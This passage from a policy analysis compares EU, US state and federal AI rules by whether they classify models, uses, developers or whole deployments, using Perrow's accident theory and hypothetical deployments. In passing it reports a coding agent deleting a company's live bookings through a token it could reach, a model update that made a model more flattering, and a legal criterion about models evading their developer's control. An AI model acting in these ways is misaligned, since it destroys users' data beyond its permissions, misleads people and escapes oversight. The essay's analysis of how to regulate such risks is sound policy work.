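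When the Commission designates a model itself, it can consider the wider criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include how autonomous the model is, which tools it can access, and how many businesses use it. The Act also defines systemic risk partly by whether harm can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", which resembles Perrow's account of tight coupling. Many deployments can share one model, and these provisions fit that problem better than the threshold does.

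A provider still has these duties when its model is built into a product. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can place a model on the market by integrating it into an application, offering it for download or providing it through a cloud service. The Commission adds that not every modification creates a new model, so a business that makes small changes does not automatically become the model's provider. A recruitment tool can therefore fall under both sets of rules, with one company responsible for the model and another for the tool.

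### Dates in force

As of December 2026, the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply, but its rules for high-risk systems do not. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
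| High-risk AI in products that EU safety law covers | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The postponement came from amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), they entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules would have applied. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. By October 2026, they had published one standard, and the rest were still in development. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

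The EU is therefore regulating models well before it regulates most uses. The delay in the standards explains this at least as well as any decision that models matter more than uses.

### Laws on frontier developers

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois are alike enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. Illinois modelled its law largely on the other two. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer.

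This threshold is ten times the EU's, so the model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would count as having systemic risk in the EU but would not count as a frontier model in Illinois.

The heavier duties in Illinois also depend on the company's size. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. It has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and pay for an independent audit every year. A smaller company with an equally capable model has to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and report critical safety incidents. Two identical models could therefore have very different safeguards because one company earns more.

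The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model must materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight";
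- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a model misreads the same drug abbreviation in hundreds of hospitals, and more than 50 patients die. The Illinois definition doesn't cover this case, because the model did not help with a weapon, commit a crime or evade anyone's control, and the deaths were not a single incident. Yet a rule about models ought to be most useful for a shared fault like this. A worldwide outage at the provider would probably fall outside the definition too, however much harm it did.

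The definition also excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. Whether it did should be easy to decide in a component failure accident. It is harder to decide in a system accident because each of several small faults may be necessary and none sufficient. The PocketOS accident was far too small for the Illinois law to cover, but in a larger accident of the same kind, a court would have to decide whether the model materially contributed.

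The three states' laws differ in their start dates, their reporting deadlines and how they check compliance. California's law has applied since January 2026 and gives companies 15 days to report a critical incident. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's law takes effect the same day and also allows 72 hours, but the frameworks and audits for large developers start only in 2028. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

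### Colorado's law on decisions

Colorado had a law on high-risk AI systems, somewhat like the EU's, but in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by xAI delays it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" about someone in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential public services. The output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The bill therefore classifies particular uses of a tool. It covers an employer that uses a model to rank applicants, but not one that uses the same model only to schedule their interviews.

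The law exempts tools used only to summarise, translate, draft or present information for human review. It also exempts general chatbots if nobody markets or sets them up for consequential decisions and their usage policy forbids such decisions. A company does not count as a developer if its component ends up in a covered tool without the company's actual knowledge, which protects makers of general-purpose models from responsibility for uses they never learned about.

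Developers that do fall under the law must tell their customers about a tool's intended uses, known limitations and unsuitable uses. They must also give notice of any update likely to affect the tool's performance. Such a notice would have been useful to customers when OpenAI's GPT-4o update made the model more flattering. But the law requires notice only "within a reasonable time", so the notice could come after the update.

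People who receive an adverse decision can ask for a human review. The reviewer must have training, the authority to overrule the tool, and access to the main evidence, and must not default to the tool's output. This describes a working approval step better than anything in the EU's classification rules. However, the review happens only after the decision, and only as far as it is "commercially reasonable".

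### Federal proposals

No US federal law classifies AI by model, use or developer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

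Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

A requirement for approval before release would apply to a model when most of its uses are still unknown. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would instead apply to something a model had already done. If a coding agent deleted a rental company's bookings, a court would presumably have to examine the whole deployment to decide what the model had done and what its user had allowed.

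### Deployments A to D under each law

Suppose the model in deployments A to D took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and its developer has revenue of $2 billion. Suppose also that the companies selling the assistant and the coding agent have consistently excluded high-risk uses. The table shows which deployments each set of rules would cover, directly or through the model, once the rules apply. It also includes a version of A in which the insurance office uses the assistant to price life insurance.

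| | A: letters | A: pricing | B: isolated coding agent | C: agent with live database | D: linked copies in a shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU, systemic-risk models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado | No | Yes | No | No | No |

None of the rules distinguishes B from C. The rules on models and developers apply equally to all the deployments. The EU's rules on uses and Colorado's law single out the pricing office, where a clerk may have days to check a premium and can correct it later. They don't cover C and D, the deployments closest to the complex, tightly coupled corner of Perrow's chart.

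This doesn't mean the legislators made a mistake. Being wrongly refused life insurance is a harm the law has good reason to prevent, even if the insurer's systems are linear and loosely coupled. The EU's high-risk class also protects fundamental rights, which Perrow's chart doesn't measure.

The legal classes can still match positions on the chart by coincidence. Annex III covers AI in the supply of water, gas and electricity, where a fault can spread quickly. If C's agent were a safety component in a water company's control system, it would be high-risk. But an agent that could only propose changes for an engineer to approve would also be high-risk if it had the same intended purpose and no exemption applied.

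### Permissions, reversibility and approval

Few of the legal tests turn on permissions, reversibility or approval steps, the features that did most to move deployments on the chart.

An approval step can affect how some laws treat an AI system. Colorado exempts drafting tools only if they prepare material for human review. Illinois defines one kind of catastrophic risk partly by the absence of human oversight, but the harm must also be enormous and amount to a cyberattack or crime. The EU's exemptions depend on how much the AI contributes to a decision, so a reviewer can help to show that the contribution is small, but having a reviewer does not by itself change the system's class.

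The EU's criteria for designating models with systemic risk mention the tools a model has access to. But each model gets a single classification, which cannot distinguish a customer who gave the agent a token with narrow permissions from one who gave it access to the whole account.

Under Article 7 of the EU Act, when the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it must take account of how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome and whether a person can override the system. Once a use is on the list, a provider cannot take its system out of the high-risk class by adding a 48-hour delay.

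The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has a rule that would have been directly relevant to PocketOS. Companies that handle personal data must be able to restore access to it promptly after a technical incident, where appropriate to the risk. The rule applies to a company's whole system, whether an agent, an employee or a fire destroyed the data, and doesn't require classifying the AI.

### Arguments for regulating models and developers

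Rules for models can correct a fault for every customer at once, which is valuable because copies of a model tend to share their errors. These rules also apply to few companies, so a regulator needs fewer staff than it would to inspect thousands of deployments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents another argument for California's approach, that making developers publish their safety practices and report incidents lets the state build evidence for future rules without halting a valuable technology.

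The main objection is that a model's risk depends on its context, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. A developer that passes every test may still sell its model to the company in deployment C. Rules for models work better on faults present in many deployments, but the Illinois law covers only a narrow group of these faults.

Training compute is also a crude measure. It is easy to check and available before release, but it doesn't show how a model behaves. The models in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise behaved very differently, but a compute threshold would put them in one class if all of them were above it.

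Revenue is an even cruder criterion. The best argument for it is that a company with $500 million in revenue can afford audits that a start-up may not be able to. The California Legislature acknowledges in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need more legislation.

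Enforcement is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions to find violations of its law. Illinois's annual audits partly address this by checking whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework, but a developer's compliance cannot establish that a customer's deployment is safe.

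### Arguments for regulating uses

A rule about uses can follow harm more closely. The European Commission argues that its fixed list of uses keeps the rules proportionate and spares most AI systems in the listed areas. A company can check whether its use is on the list without measuring complexity or coupling, which have no standard measure for AI.

A list covers only the uses someone thought of in advance. A hospital's discharge letter can contain a fatal dose, but drafting such letters is not one of the uses in Annex III. The hospital's tool could be high-risk through the other route if it counted as a medical device and needed an outside assessment, but a general writing assistant probably would not qualify. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses, which helps more with uses that have already caused trouble than with the unexpected interactions that concerned Perrow.

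Critics also disagree about whether rules on uses are too strict or too weak. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July amendments mostly bought time. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that Colorado exempts many organisations likely to use automated decisions and that individuals cannot sue.

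Both criticisms could be right, since they concern different laws. They also point to a problem with any fixed class. If the class carries heavy duties, companies will press for exemptions, and each exemption makes the class a less reliable guide to where harm can occur.

### Arguments for regulating whole systems

A rule that classified each deployment, or the larger system around it, would fit Perrow's theory best. It could distinguish B from C because the assessor would have to look at what the agent can reach, how fast its actions take effect and who can stop it. Kroll and colleagues' view that safety is an emergent property supports such a rule, as does aviation's practice of assessing the aircraft first.

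Assessing deployments individually is difficult because it takes so much work. The RobotCorp exercise took about 48 person-weeks for one imaginary deployment. At that rate, 1,000 deployments would take 48,000 person-weeks, or about 1,000 people working for a year. Detailed assessments are practical in aviation because a manufacturer builds many aircraft to one design, but a small company's coding agent may be the only one with its combination of tools, instructions and passwords.

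Regulators could reduce the cost by fully assessing only some systems. A short questionnaire might cover whether an agent can act without approval, whether people can undo its actions, and what else it can reach. Based on the answers, A and B would need little more work, while C and D would need a full assessment. The questionnaire would also be easier to update than a full safety case when a customer changed a permission.

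The questionnaire would depend on customers knowing the answers. PocketOS, for example, might honestly have reported that its agent could not reach the live database. An inspector who searched the files the agent could read might have found the token, but that search would require some of the work the questionnaire was meant to avoid.
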